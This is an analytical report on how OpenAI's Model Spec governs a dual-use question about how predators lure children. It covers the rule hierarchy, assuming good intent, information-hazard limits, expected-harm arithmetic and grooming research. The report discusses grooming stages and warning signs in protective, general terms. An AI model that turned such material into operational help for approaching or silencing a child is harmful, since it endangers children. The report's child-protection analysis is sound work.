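# The OpenAI Model Spec and questions about how predators lure children

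## What the Model Spec is and what it prints on this question

The Model Spec is a public document in which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes how it wants its AI models to behave. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and has kept revising it. The document consists of rules, commentary on them, and short sample conversations in which OpenAI marks some replies as compliant and others as violations.

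Questions about how other people do harm are among the harder requests for any such document to address. In one example, which this report calls the luring question, a user who shows no sign of ill intent asks which tactics predators commonly use to lure children. The user is presumably a parent, a teacher, or someone who has just read an upsetting news story. But someone who means to abuse a child could type the same words, and the model has little other information about who is asking.

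Grooming is when an abuser gains the trust of a child, and often of the adults around the child, in order to abuse the child. A description of grooming helps parents, and might help abusers, because it covers what tends to work. A mother who has learned that abusers often try to win over the parents too may be more wary of a very helpful neighbour, but someone with bad intentions could use the same information as advice. In the April 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) calls information with both beneficial and harmful uses "dual-use" and adds that the company is still exploring how to balance access against harm.

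So the model cannot answer only the parents, because anyone who sends the same question may get its answer. The only choices left are whether to answer and how much detail to include.

### What OpenAI uses the document for

In the first version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2024) described the document as guidelines for researchers and data labellers who produce material for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that technique, people judge a model's replies, and training then pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. OpenAI had not yet used the document this way, and it was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) makes the firmer claim that it is training its models to align with the document's principles, but concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" them.

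A line in the Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends but weaker evidence of what ChatGPT will do in a given conversation. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of how well models adhere to such documents, says that developers in general promise compliance but "significant gaps remain".

OpenAI also tests its models against the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause in the document. A grader model receives the Model Spec, the conversation with the tested model's reply, and a brief rubric explaining what compliance means in that scenario. It scores the reply from 1 to 7 five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

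OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec for the public, giving transparency and open discussion as its reasons, and it dedicated the February 2025 version to the public domain, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), a review of the first version, lists several benefits of publication for outsiders, including a way to tell whether a given reply is intended and whether the company has met its own standard. A parent whom ChatGPT has just refused to answer can look up whether the refusal was policy or a mistake, provided the text covers her case.

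The October 2025 version opens with an overview of goals, and two of its commitments bear on her case from opposite sides. OpenAI promises that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate grave harms, including child abuse. It also promises, for its own products such as ChatGPT, that people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. An answer to the luring question could plausibly fall under either commitment. OpenAI lists "harmful instructions" as one of its main categories of risk and calls such cases particularly challenging, because helping the user and preventing harm conflict directly. It writes that broad goals cannot dictate what to do in a specific case of that kind, so the rest of the document gives detailed instructions, with a ranking that settles which instruction takes precedence.

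### The order of authority

In May 2024 the ranking was short. Messages from the platform, meaning OpenAI, came first, then those from the developer, then those from the user, then the output of tools such as a web browser. A developer here is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models; a user is whoever types into it. OpenAI placed the Model Spec itself at the platform level. In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level "root" and set it above a separate "system" level. The October 2025 version has this order:

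| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who or what can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules; OpenAI, by system message |
| Developer | The developer, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | The levels above; developers can change the defaults |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | The levels above; users can change the defaults |
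| Guideline | The softest defaults in the Model Spec | Any level above, even through context alone |

Text that a user quotes, and anything a tool returns, has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Guidelines are the easiest level to override. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, without having to mention swearing. The February 2025 version already included this example (OpenAI, 2025).

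When a new message arrives, the assistant (OpenAI's word for the model as a participant in the conversation) first collects every instruction that might apply. It then follows all of them except those that conflict with the wording or evident intent of a higher-level instruction, those that a later message at the same level has replaced, and those that look like mistakes.

When a parent asks ChatGPT how predators lure children, with no outside developer involved, her request is a user-level instruction, and it stands unless something at a higher level rules it out. A refusal therefore needs a basis at a higher level, and an unpleasant subject is not enough. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also has a guideline that the assistant should never avoid a topic solely because it is sensitive or controversial.

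A developer's instructions can change the response. In one Model Spec example, a developer has set up an assistant to give recipes and culinary advice. When a user asks for the latest sports news, the compliant assistant steers the user back to cooking. It would presumably respond in a similar way to a question about how predators lure children, but that would not be evidence of OpenAI's view of the subject. Determining whether a refusal reflects the Model Spec requires first knowing whose instruction produced it.

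When two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI wants the model to default to inaction. The luring question does not seem to involve such a conflict, because the April 2025 rule on information hazards, OpenAI's name for detailed and actionable help towards illicit or harmful acts, already covers dual-use questions. Under that rule, the model should reply with neutral facts and leave out the operational detail. If protecting children and informing parents were instead treated as conflicting root-level duties, the parent would get no answer.

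### How to read a worked example

A worked example has a title, followed by the messages, labeled by sender, and one or more candidate replies. OpenAI labels each reply "compliant" or "violation", or occasionally "minor issues" for something in between. The first version of the Spec used ticks and crosses, and the blog post that launched it, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, used "ideal response" and "non-ideal response". A brief note under some replies explains the verdict.

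In one example of the format, from April 2025, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The compliant reply stays vague about the facts and dwells on the pleasure of finding a surprise under the pillow. The violation says flatly that the tooth fairy is a myth. Because that is accurate, a reader could easily miss OpenAI's objection without the note underneath, which points out that the user might be a parent with a child listening. The example teaches a model to consider who is likely to be asking, a habit that applies to other questions too.

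Each compliant reply in the Model Spec shows one acceptable answer, which the assistant doesn't have to repeat word for word. Some examples include two compliant replies that differ a good deal. If a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, the assistant may either decline or write a non-explicit scene.

Many replies break off with "[...]", which marks material that OpenAI has left out, often everything after the first sentence. Sometimes the brackets contain a description of the missing part, for instance that a web search takes place at that point. For most subjects, the reader loses little. The omission matters more with dual-use information, where the dispute is often about the part left out. An example that approved only the opening line of an answer would show that the model should answer, but not how specific the answer may get. A description inside the brackets can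 fill some of that gap, so it deserves close attention.

OpenAI keeps the evaluation prompts separate from the worked examples. The Model Spec's public repository contains the source text, an archive of versions released since February 2025, and a folder of prompts for testing models in challenging situations, with a warning that some of the prompts may be upsetting. Each file in the folder corresponds to a passage of the Spec. A question could well be in that folder, or among the 596 conversations that Guo and Wolfe describe, without being a worked example.

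### Whether the luring question is in the text

No worked example on how predators lure children has turned up in the Model Spec. The official page for the first version, from May 2024, lists the titles of its examples, and none concerns luring. A private copy of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) with every example written out has nothing on it either. There is little reason to doubt the copy, since Mowshowitz's review quotes several of the same conversations in the same words. There is also no such example in the February 2025 rules on harmful requests, the April 2025 passages on good faith and on information hazards, or the October 2025 version.

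The evidence is thinner for the remaining revisions, those of September 2025, December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's release notes describe the changes in each, and none is an example about luring. The December revision is the closest in subject because it added the Under-18 Principles, a section on how models should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, lists requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the areas where the model should take extra care with teenagers. Someone asking about predators may be a fourteen-year-old who is uneasy about a particular adult. However, release notes cover the main changes, and the August notes mention "a few other small changes" without listing them, so a new example about luring could have been added without appearing in the notes.

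The luring question is best treated as a case that the printed rules have to cover without a specific example. Which printed example is closest depends on what one compares. By subject, the closest in the April 2025 version is a user's request for a story about a school pupil having sex with a teacher, which the assistant must refuse. The resemblance is superficial, because that user wants sexual content about a minor, which OpenAI prohibits in every context, while the parent wants to know how adults get close enough to children to abuse them. A model that matched on vocabulary might confuse the two and refuse the parent's question.

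The Model Spec example closest in structure to the luring question is about shoplifting deterrence. A shopkeeper asks which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. The compliant reply lists common methods, and the violating reply is only "I can't help with that." The April 2025 version puts the list in brackets and describes it as containing methods but no detailed instructions for carrying them out. In both questions, someone trying to prevent harm asks how the people who cause it operate, and those people could read the reply too.

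The shopkeeper in the shoplifting example mentions the shop, whereas the luring question as defined here comes with no stated role. Child abuse is also far more serious than the theft of a jacket. That could support either refusing or answering, because it raises the harm both of helping an abuser and of failing to help a parent. Someone who thinks the risk of helping an abuser matters more will not accept that the shoplifting example applies here. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the preamble should help resolve ambiguity about how a rule applies. It can only help so far here, because the opening pages contain both the promise about child abuse and the promise about safety-critical information.

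Guo and Wolfe write that, in theory, the Model Spec alone should be enough for a grader to judge a reply. In practice, the grader did better with a short, human-checked note on what compliance meant in the specific scenario. A worked example helps a reader in a similar way, but for the luring question the reader has to use one about shoplifting.

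## Why the person asking gets the benefit of the doubt

With no worked example to settle the luring question, the place to start is OpenAI's rule for requests that have both an innocent and a guilty reading. The rule has the title "Assume best intentions". In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI puts it at root level. It gives the assistant three "implicit biases" for reading ambiguous instructions:

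- The assistant should generally assume that users have the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person, and so avoid needless clarifying questions.
- It should read requests helpfully and respectfully, on the assumption that the user means well.
- Without evidence to the contrary, it should assume that users lean slightly towards kindness, self-actualization, the pursuit of truth and the flourishing of humanity.

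OpenAI calls these biases subtle and says they are only defaults, which must never override instructions from higher levels. That is slightly odd in a root-level rule, because nothing ranks above root. Presumably the assistant can use the biases to work out what an unclear request means, but they don't permit anything that another rule forbids.

The assumption about the average, reasonable person matters most for the luring question. A reasonable person who asks how predators lure children is probably worried about a child or has just read about a case. Assuming that the user means well leads to the same reading. The presumed leaning towards kindness and truth adds little here. OpenAI connects it mainly to a separate guideline on when the assistant should mention that a conversation is drifting away from the user's long-term goals.

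OpenAI concludes from the assumption of good intent that the assistant should never refuse unless the chain of command requires it. It defends this on grounds of intellectual freedom, arguing that a model that avoided certain topics in every conversation might shut some viewpoints out of public life. That reason fits a political question better than a parent's, since ChatGPT doesn't exclude anyone's viewpoint by declining to describe grooming. The concern about scale still applies, because a policy of refusing would affect every parent who asked.

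Two of OpenAI's worked examples show the mistake the rule should prevent. In one, a user types only "legal insider trading". The compliant reply explains how company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares. The violating reply apologizes and says that insider trading is illegal, which ignores the word "legal". In the other, a user wants help with content that makes a competitor look bad. A reply that declines to spread false information is a violation, because nothing in the request suggested that the content would be false. The compliant reply offers to write about the strengths of the user's own product and asks what they are. A question about how predators lure children also contains alarming words, and a model could make the same kind of mistake in answering it.

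If some reasonable readings of a request fit the Model Spec's principles and others don't, the rule also requires the assistant to assume best intentions and not judge the user. As worded, the innocent reading only has to be reasonable, even if a guilty one is more likely, which is more generous than most people would be when weighing risks.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more practical reason why such guidance is necessary. The assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current conversation. It rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, what will happen to the answer, or what safeguards exist outside the model. OpenAI therefore settles many such judgment calls in advance.

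### The shoplifting pair

OpenAI's launch post of May 2024 includes two requests about shoplifting. In one, a user asks for tips for getting away with it, and the ideal response is a refusal. The non-ideal response begins by offering "effective shoplifting methods". In the other, the shopkeeper asks which methods to look out for, and the ideal response offers "common shoplifting methods to watch for". The October 2025 version of the Model Spec keeps the shopkeeper as a worked example and mentions the refused request only in the text around it.

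The two lists would overlap a great deal, because a shopkeeper should know about the methods that work. OpenAI concedes that someone could misuse deterrence tips as shoplifting tips. So the information alone can't explain why one user gets an answer and the other doesn't. Part of the reason is probably that a would-be thief needs to know what staff fail to notice, while a shopkeeper needs to know what to look for. The would-be thief has also said they plan to steal, which OpenAI treats as a reason in itself to refuse.

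The luring question is much closer to the shopkeeper's request than to the thief's. The user asks what predators do, in the third person, while a user in the thief's position would ask how to win a child's trust without the parents noticing, and few people would confuse the two. The luring question lacks the shopkeeper's opening remark about running a store, but anyone can type such a remark, so its absence may not matter much.

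In the commentary next to the example, OpenAI admits that it is "not ideal" for the assistant to provide information in one framing that it would refuse in another. It adds that withholding all knowledge that could in theory have a negative use would be impractical. It regards the abuse of such answers as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", to be handled under its usage policies, possibly with action against the user's account. A copy of the first draft, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), already has this wording. In the launch post of the same month, OpenAI more casually attributed the problem to "the nature of knowledge at times".

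OpenAI has to tolerate some misuse, because a model that withheld everything with a conceivable bad use couldn't explain door locks or medicines. But this practical argument doesn't establish that OpenAI has to tolerate the misuse of knowledge about grooming. That knowledge has a bad use in practice, and a model could decline that one subject and remain useful for nearly everything else.

Calling the problem human misuse is a claim about who is responsible. If a thief poses as a shopkeeper to get the list, the thief is the one who has done wrong, and OpenAI has no reason to train the model to stop giving shopkeepers the list. That seems right about blame, but blaming an abuser does not make the harmed child any better off. To show that answering is a good policy, OpenAI would also need some reason to think that the answers do more good than harm across everyone who asks.

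### Why the assistant may not ask

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rule against facilitating illicit behaviour, an unclear motive is normally no reason to withhold an answer that no other rule forbids. The assistant must also "never ask the user to clarify their intent" as a way of deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The compliant reply calculates the volume and briefly notes that explosives are dangerous. Refusing, or asking whether the user intends to build the bomb, violates the rule.

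The ban still lets the assistant ask questions for other reasons. In one compliant reply, the assistant declines to give a user a mayor's personal phone number, then invites the user to explain why they want to contact the mayor so that it can suggest an official channel. The number stays private whatever the user replies. By the same logic, the assistant could presumably ask a parent how old her child is to tailor its advice.

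OpenAI gives no reason for the ban, but a good one is that the user's reply would be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that one asker in 1,000 means harm, and that 99% of harmless askers and 95% of ill-intentioned ones would give a protective reason if the assistant asked for one. Among the people who gave such a reason, about 0.96 in 1,000 would mean harm, which is almost the same rate as before, so the assistant would have put every parent under suspicion for almost no information.

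The question would catch some of the careless 5%, but they could then open a new conversation and pass the test. For some honest users, the question would also cause more than a moment of awkwardness. Someone who was abused as a child and wants to understand what happened may not want to explain herself to a chatbot, and may leave instead.

The ban also fits the limited role that OpenAI gives the model. Another root-level rule forbids the assistant from adopting the goal of acting as an "enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI says the model will often lack the context to judge whether users are misusing text they supply for translation or editing, and leaves blocking and monitoring to other parts of the system. A monitoring system could in principle look for patterns across many conversations, while an assistant answering a single question about predators usually has only a sentence or two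 to go on.

### The argument for answering

The rules therefore create a presumption that the assistant should answer. Whether that presumption is wise for a question about luring children depends on an argument that OpenAI leaves mostly implicit. It goes roughly like this:

1. Most people who ask which tactics predators use to lure children want to protect a child, or at any rate mean no harm.
2. A general answer helps them.
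3. The same answer adds little to what an abuser already knows or could easily find out.
4. Refusing everybody therefore costs more than it saves.

Most people who ask how predators lure children are probably harmless. Parents, teachers and people who have just read the news surely outnumber people planning to abuse a child. The wording is some evidence too, because a person planning abuse would seldom call himself a predator and would probably want something more specific. But the relevant figure is the share of questions, not people, and someone planning abuse has a stronger motive to ask than the average parent and may ask many times. The Model Spec contains no estimate of this share. A large error in judging it would not overturn the premise, since even with one ill-intentioned asker in 100 the great majority would be harmless, but it would matter to anyone adding up the consequences.

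How much an answer helps depends on its content. A paragraph about strangers offering sweets won't do much for a parent whose child spends afternoons alone with a trusted coach. It also depends on what the parent could find elsewhere. If she gets a refusal, she can search the web or ring a child-protection charity, and a considerate refusal would suggest this. That recovers part of what she lost. But the refusal then looks rather pointless, because a charity's advice for parents would presumably describe the same tactics, and an abuser can follow the same suggestion.

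OpenAI's treatment of extremist recruitment suggests that it sees the protective value of such descriptions. In a worked example from October 2025, a user asks for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS. The reply that complies with the Spec declines to write one, but it explains that these pamphlets tend to set up an "us vs. them" story, promise belonging and push for quick action. It also offers warning signs that someone may be a target, and ways for families and teachers to respond. OpenAI is therefore willing to have its models describe recruiters' methods in general terms, even to a user who has just requested propaganda. A person who only asks how predators lure children has given much less cause for concern. The comparison isn't perfect, since a pamphlet addresses a crowd and grooming usually takes place in private, where fewer people could notice and step in.

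The claim that the answer adds little for abusers is the part of the argument most open to challenge. OpenAI considers added risk in one part of the October 2025 version, the rule that lets the assistant translate or edit restricted material that the user has pasted in. OpenAI argues that the "incremental risk" of transforming text the user already has is minimal. Other tools could do the same job, and there are many legitimate uses. This reasoning applies only partly to well-known grooming tactics, because a user who pastes in a text clearly has it, while a tactic's appearance in a charity leaflet doesn't show that a particular abuser has read the leaflet.

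The first draft came closer to a general principle. Under its rule on information hazards, which dealt mainly with weapons of mass destruction, the assistant was to default to providing information that has reasonable other uses or is "generally easy to find online". The October 2025 rule on information hazards has no such sentence. The privacy rule requires the assistant to withhold private information about people even if it is online, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think public availability always justifies an answer.

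The excuse is probably sound for the luring question, up to a point. An experienced abuser would learn little from a list of common tactics, because it describes what people like him do, but someone with the inclination and no experience might learn something. A parent could also find whatever information an abuser could easily find. But someone intent on abuse will probably keep looking after a refusal, while a parent with a vague worry may well drop the subject. If so, a refusal hinders the parent more than the abuser.

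### Putting numbers on it

The trade-off fits into one line. The assistant should answer if

(1 − p)B > pUH

Here p is the share of askers who mean harm, and B is the average benefit of the answer to everyone else. U is how much the answer raises an abuser's chance of success beyond what other sources already allow, and H is the harm if the abuser succeeds. The left side is the expected benefit per question and the right side is the expected harm. The formula groups curious people and novelists with parents, so B has to be low enough to reflect their smaller benefit.

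Suppose one asker in 1,000 means harm (p = 0.001) and the answer raises an abuser's chance of success by one in 10,000 (U = 0.0001). The right side is then H divided by 10 million, so the harm must be about 10 million times the benefit before refusing is better. If the answer raises the abuser's chance by one in 100 (U = 0.01), the threshold drops to about 100,000 times the benefit. These figures and those in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

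| Share of askers who mean harm | Threshold if U = 0.0001 | Threshold if U = 0.01 | Threshold if U = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | H is about 10 million times B | about 100,000 times | about 10,000 times |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 million times | about 10,000 times | about 1,000 times |

A tenfold error about who is asking changes the arithmetic as much as a tenfold error about uplift. The verdict still depends mainly on uplift, partly because the assistant can change uplift by choosing what to write, but can't choose who asks or how bad abuse is. Uplift could also vary enormously between answers. A paragraph of common knowledge might give an abuser almost no help, while a plan for approaching a particular child could give him a great deal. An argument that justifies writing the paragraph could fail for the plan, even if the same people asked for both.

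### When the harm is child abuse

A threshold of 10 million may not leave a comfortable margin. If the typical benefit is that a parent feels slightly better informed, many people would say that the abuse of a child outweighs it by a factor of more than 10 million. This is the serious version of the complaint that OpenAI's example concerns theft. A shop can absorb some stolen stock, but nobody would weigh child abuse so casually.

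The reply is that the benefit and the harm are partly the same thing. What a protective asker hopes to get from the answer is a better chance of preventing abuse. Call that chance q, and suppose that the abuse she might prevent is as bad as the abuse that an ill-intentioned asker might commit. Then B equals qH. The harm appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(1 − p)q > pU

If 10 million people ask and 10,000 of them mean harm, an answer that raises each abuser's chance of success by one in 10,000 leads to one additional case of abuse. Answering is better if the other 9.99 million people prevent more than one case between them, which is easy to believe. If the answer raises the chance by one in 100, they must prevent more than 100 cases, and if it raises the chance by one in 10, more than 1,000, which is much less obvious. Because the harm and the benefit are both counted in cases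 of abuse, the gravity of abuse doesn't affect the comparison, but how much the answer helps abusers does.

Some people will reject the cancellation, perhaps because they think helping to cause an abuse is worse than failing to prevent one. OpenAI seems to have some sympathy with that view, given its promise that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate child abuse. The formula can reflect this view by giving more weight to cases the answer helped to cause. If one such case counts as much as 100 cases that the answer failed to prevent, even the mildest answer in the illustration is justified only if the harmless askers prevent more than 100 cases. Someone who thinks no number of prevented cases could make up for one that the model assisted will want a refusal whenever the uplift is above zero, though that view would also make it hard to defend printing the leaflet.

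Uncertainty about the uplift is another problem, perhaps a more practical one. Suppose OpenAI is 99% sure that the answer raises an abuser's chance by only one in 10,000, but allows a 1% chance that the true figure is one in 10. The average is then about 0.0011, and the expected number of additional cases among the 10 million askers rises from one to 11. Most of that risk comes from the 1% chance that OpenAI has badly misjudged the answer. Even people who accept the case for answering therefore have some reason to leave out anything whose usefulness to an abuser is hard to assess.

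### A purpose that anyone can claim

The more severe the harm, the harder a rule should be to get around. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the first draft's rule on information hazards split into one rule for catastrophic harms and another for self-harm. He thought one of them needed to be far more robust to workarounds. A rule about shoplifting may be good enough even if thieves can get around it by claiming to own a shop, but it is reasonable to ask for a stronger rule when child abusers can get around it simply by claiming to be parents.

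OpenAI takes this kind of pretence seriously elsewhere. In a worked example from October 2025, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says which candidate he is thinking of voting for and asks the assistant to change his view. The assistant may offer neutral information and general arguments, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him, even though he asked for it. OpenAI explains in a note that otherwise anyone could get round the policy by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI also allows no "good cause" exception for restricted content, even when the purpose looks like legitimate research. And if a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the assistant helps with the claim but not with copying the signature.

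The shopkeeper's story seems to get more lenient treatment, and the most likely explanation is that OpenAI doesn't need it to be true. The father in the political example wants something that OpenAI would withhold from everyone, so his story can't change the answer. The shopkeeper gets a list of methods without instructions for carrying them out, and OpenAI has already acknowledged that a thief may read it.

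The luring question, as defined here, comes without any stated reason for asking, so there is nothing to fake. The share of ill-intentioned askers in the calculation already includes everyone who would ask it for bad reasons. If OpenAI reserved the answer for users who mention a child or a classroom, abusers would soon learn to mention one, and the people left without an answer would mostly be parents who hadn't thought to explain themselves.

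The objection still has some force. Once abusers discover that protective wording gets an answer, more of them may use it, which would raise the share of ill-intentioned askers. If that share rose from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the mildest answer in the illustration would lead to ten additional cases among 10 million askers instead of one, and an answer with an uplift of one in 100 would lead to 1,000. The assistant can't check who is asking and may not question them about it, so it can control only what its answer contains.

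## How much detail an answer may give

The Model Spec's main rule on what an answer may contain is the root-level "Don't provide information hazards". The October 2025 Model Spec forbids detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. If the information also has legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". It may also gently suggest alternatives or other resources.

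OpenAI illustrates the rule with methamphetamine. The assistant may describe the drug in general terms, name its chemical components and explain its dangers and legal status, but it may not give a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations. This line works because the facts a father needs to understand what his son may be taking are easy to separate from the instructions someone would need to make the drug.

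OpenAI makes no exception for informational or historical questions, so a chemistry student gets the same overview as the father. By the same logic, a social worker who says she trains foster parents can't get more detail about grooming than a parent who gives no reason for asking.

### Why grooming is harder than chemistry

Grooming is social conduct and involves no quantities or temperatures, so the ban on calculations is irrelevant. The ban on step-by-step instructions is hard to apply because researchers describe grooming as a sequence. *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) sets out five stages: selecting a child, gaining access and isolating the child, developing trust, getting the child used to sexual content and touch, and preventing disclosure after the abuse. *The Real Red Flags of Grooming*, from the National Children's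 Alliance, an American child-protection body, presents five stages to parents as a numbered list. A model that treated every numbered sequence as instructions would refuse to repeat that page.

That leaves "strategic insights", which OpenAI doesn't define. The three worked examples under the rule help little, since they concern a regulated virus, the amplification of a pathogen and a remotely detonated bomb. In ordinary use, a strategic insight is knowledge of what works, which an abuser wants and which is also much of what a parent wants. If the phrase covered every fact that both could use, such as that abusers tend to win over the parents too, the assistant could do little more than name grooming and condemn it.

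Much of the behaviour is also ordinary. Jeglic, Winters and Johnson (2023), in *Identification of red flag child sexual grooming behaviors*, quote an earlier review by Craven and colleagues, who wrote that the motive may be the only difference from innocent behaviour. People already know that children like attention and presents, so a general answer is less useful to an abuser than a general account of most crimes would be. Unfortunately, it is also less useful to a parent, because she can't tell from a list of kind acts which adults to worry about.

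Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines its limit by the effect of the content rather than the type of detail. In September 2025, Business Insider obtained the guidelines that Meta's contractors were using to train its chatbots. They bar content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse, according to TechBriefly's *Meta updates AI chatbot guidelines for child safety* (2025), which relays the report. Taken literally, this leaves room to explain how abuse happens, since an explanation need not do any of those things.

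Other parts of Meta's guidelines address a different danger, the chatbot's own conduct towards children, for instance by prohibiting romantic roleplay with minors. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* recounts that Meta said in August it was revising its rules, after Reuters reported that they let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Meta called the wording that allowed this erroneous. The earlier document ran to more than 200 pages and, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News, set out acceptable outputs that were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Such a rule can permit an answer without showing a contractor what a good one contains.

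An answer to a worried parent can easily avoid encouraging or endorsing abuse. It is harder to judge whether the answer enables abuse, because that depends partly on who reads it, and a contractor grading the answer can't see the reader. With OpenAI's list, the grader at least has something to check in the answer itself. Meta comes closer to OpenAI's approach in its published standard for people who post on its social networks, which prohibits content that provides instructions for child sexual exploitation.

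### Recognising grooming and carrying it out

For the luring question, it is more useful to distinguish knowledge for recognising grooming from knowledge for carrying it out. The first helps an onlooker decide what to notice and how to respond. The second helps an abuser choose, approach or silence a child, or keep other adults from noticing. OpenAI doesn't use these terms, but they would give "strategic insights" a workable meaning. An insight would be off limits if its main use was to help someone decide how to groom a child or hide the grooming.

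One way to apply the distinction is to remove a sentence from a draft answer and check whether a parent would lose anything she could notice, ask or do. If not, the sentence should probably stay out.

Jeglic and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Elliott and colleagues, who interviewed convicted abusers about their methods. One man called secrecy and blame his best weapons, because most children worry that the abuse is their fault. Elliott and colleagues concluded that parents should bring up their children with a "no secrets" attitude. A mother given only this rule might not think to tell her son that abuse would not be his fault. An answer should therefore include the abuser's explanation, even though it plainly reveals what works. It should leave out sample wording for persuading a child to keep a secret, because she can act on the warning without it.

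The assistant can give concrete examples, which arguably teach better than general warnings, by drawing them from what a parent would see or hear. For example, a daughter might mention that her coach asked her not to tell anyone about a present. This is concrete enough for a parent to learn from, and it doesn't give an abuser a script.

Deciding how much to say about which children abusers choose is harder. Jeglic and colleagues found that adults who had suffered abuse as children were more likely than others to report that they had been lonely, had lacked supervision or had not been close to their parents. They suggest counselling, closer supervision and training for teachers, so the subject is useful to a teacher. But an abuser could read the same finding as advice on whom to approach. Under the deletion test, the assistant would keep a sentence about the finding, though a strict reading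 of OpenAI's rule might exclude it.

The assistant can avoid most of this problem by presenting the finding as advice, for example that a struggling child should have several adults to confide in. An abuser could infer from this only that an isolated child is easier to reach, which is common knowledge. A detailed profile of vulnerable children would help him more, and it would add little for a mother, who already knows which child she is worried about.

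I expect that listing findings about what adults tend to overlook would be an even harder case, because they are as useful to someone who wants to escape notice as they are to a parent. A general remark that many signs look like ordinary kindness probably gives the parent most of the benefit.

An abuser could also use any list of warning signs to learn what to avoid. How much that would help him depends on the sign. Some of the most telling signs, such as sexual talk or sexual touching, are part of the abuse or lead directly to it, so he can't simply avoid them. He can try to hide them better, but he already had reason to do that.

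### Three levels of answer

The distinction suggests three levels of answer to the luring question.

| Level | What the answer contains | Likely status under the October 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern | Abusers often seek time alone with a child, win the trust of the child and the family, and push physical or sexual boundaries gradually | Permitted, as neutral and factual information |
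| Warning signs with protective steps | Behaviour that a parent or teacher could notice, what to say to the child, and whom to contact | Permitted, and more useful to a protective asker |
| Operational advice | Help with reaching a particular child, overcoming reluctance or avoiding suspicion | Forbidden |

An answer that describes the general pattern can correct the idea that the danger comes mainly from strangers without detailing any particular approach or naming an app or game. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents*, a 2026 scoping review, describes a similar progression from trust to sexual content, so a parent who knows the pattern has some idea of what to look for online.

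Describing warning signs takes more detail, but that detail mostly helps someone watching for them. An answer with this much detail might mention an adult who keeps arranging to be alone with a child, encourages secrets or talks to the child about sex. It would then suggest asking the child open questions, keeping activities within sight of other adults and contacting a child-protection service if the worry persists. The compliant reply in OpenAI's extremist pamphlet example has much the same structure.

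Operational advice is a different kind of detail, even when it is short. According to *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), abusers adjust their approach to the child's age and needs, and change it if they fear disclosure. An assistant that helped with those adjustments would be doing part of the abuser's planning. A parent does not need such help, because she can respond to worrying behaviour without knowing how to make it more effective. In the earlier calculation, operational advice could make the uplift large.

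The amount of detail in an answer is a rather poor measure of its danger. A long answer about the signs of grooming and how to respond to them may help an abuser less than a single sentence of advice about a particular family would.

### What the warning signs are worth

The case for the middle level depends on whether the signs distinguish abusers from harmless adults. Winters and colleagues drew up a list of 77 possible grooming behaviours and asked experts to rate how relevant each one was. *The Sexual Grooming Scale*, a later paper, reports that the list came from 51 articles and books, and that 18 of the 44 experts the researchers approached took part. The experts' ratings reduced the list to 42 behaviours.

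The lowest-rated behaviours on the final list scored 0.78 and the highest-rated ones left off it scored 0.72, a difference of one vote among 18 experts (14 versus 13). The exercise also showed only which behaviours experts consider relevant, and these experts had published much of the literature from which the list was drawn.

Researchers don't agree on how common grooming is either. Winters and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of abusers groom their victims, whereas Jeglic and colleagues cite a survey in which 99% of adults who had suffered abuse reported at least one of the 42 behaviours. Differing definitions probably account for much of the gap. Bennett and O'Donohue (2020) call the definitions highly variable and note that grooming does not occur in every case of abuse. The 99% figure also means little without a comparison group, since many people who were never abused also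 experienced some of these behaviours, such as getting presents from an uncle.

Jeglic and colleagues made that comparison by recruiting 913 American adults online, of whom 411 had been sexually abused before age 18 and 502 had not. Those who had been abused described their abuser. The others described a man they had a lot of contact with as children, and the researchers randomly assigned them to choose a relative, someone outside the family such as a friend, or a community figure such as a coach.

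The behaviours differed greatly in how well they separated the groups:

- Sexual talk, exposure to sexual content and boundary-breaking touch were between four and 34 times as likely in the abuse group.
- Separating the child from family and friends was 20 times as likely.
- Spending time with the family to gain access to the child was 3.8 times as likely, and doing things alone with the child 3.4 times.
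- Behaviours that build trust, such as giving a child attention, showed the smallest differences as a group.

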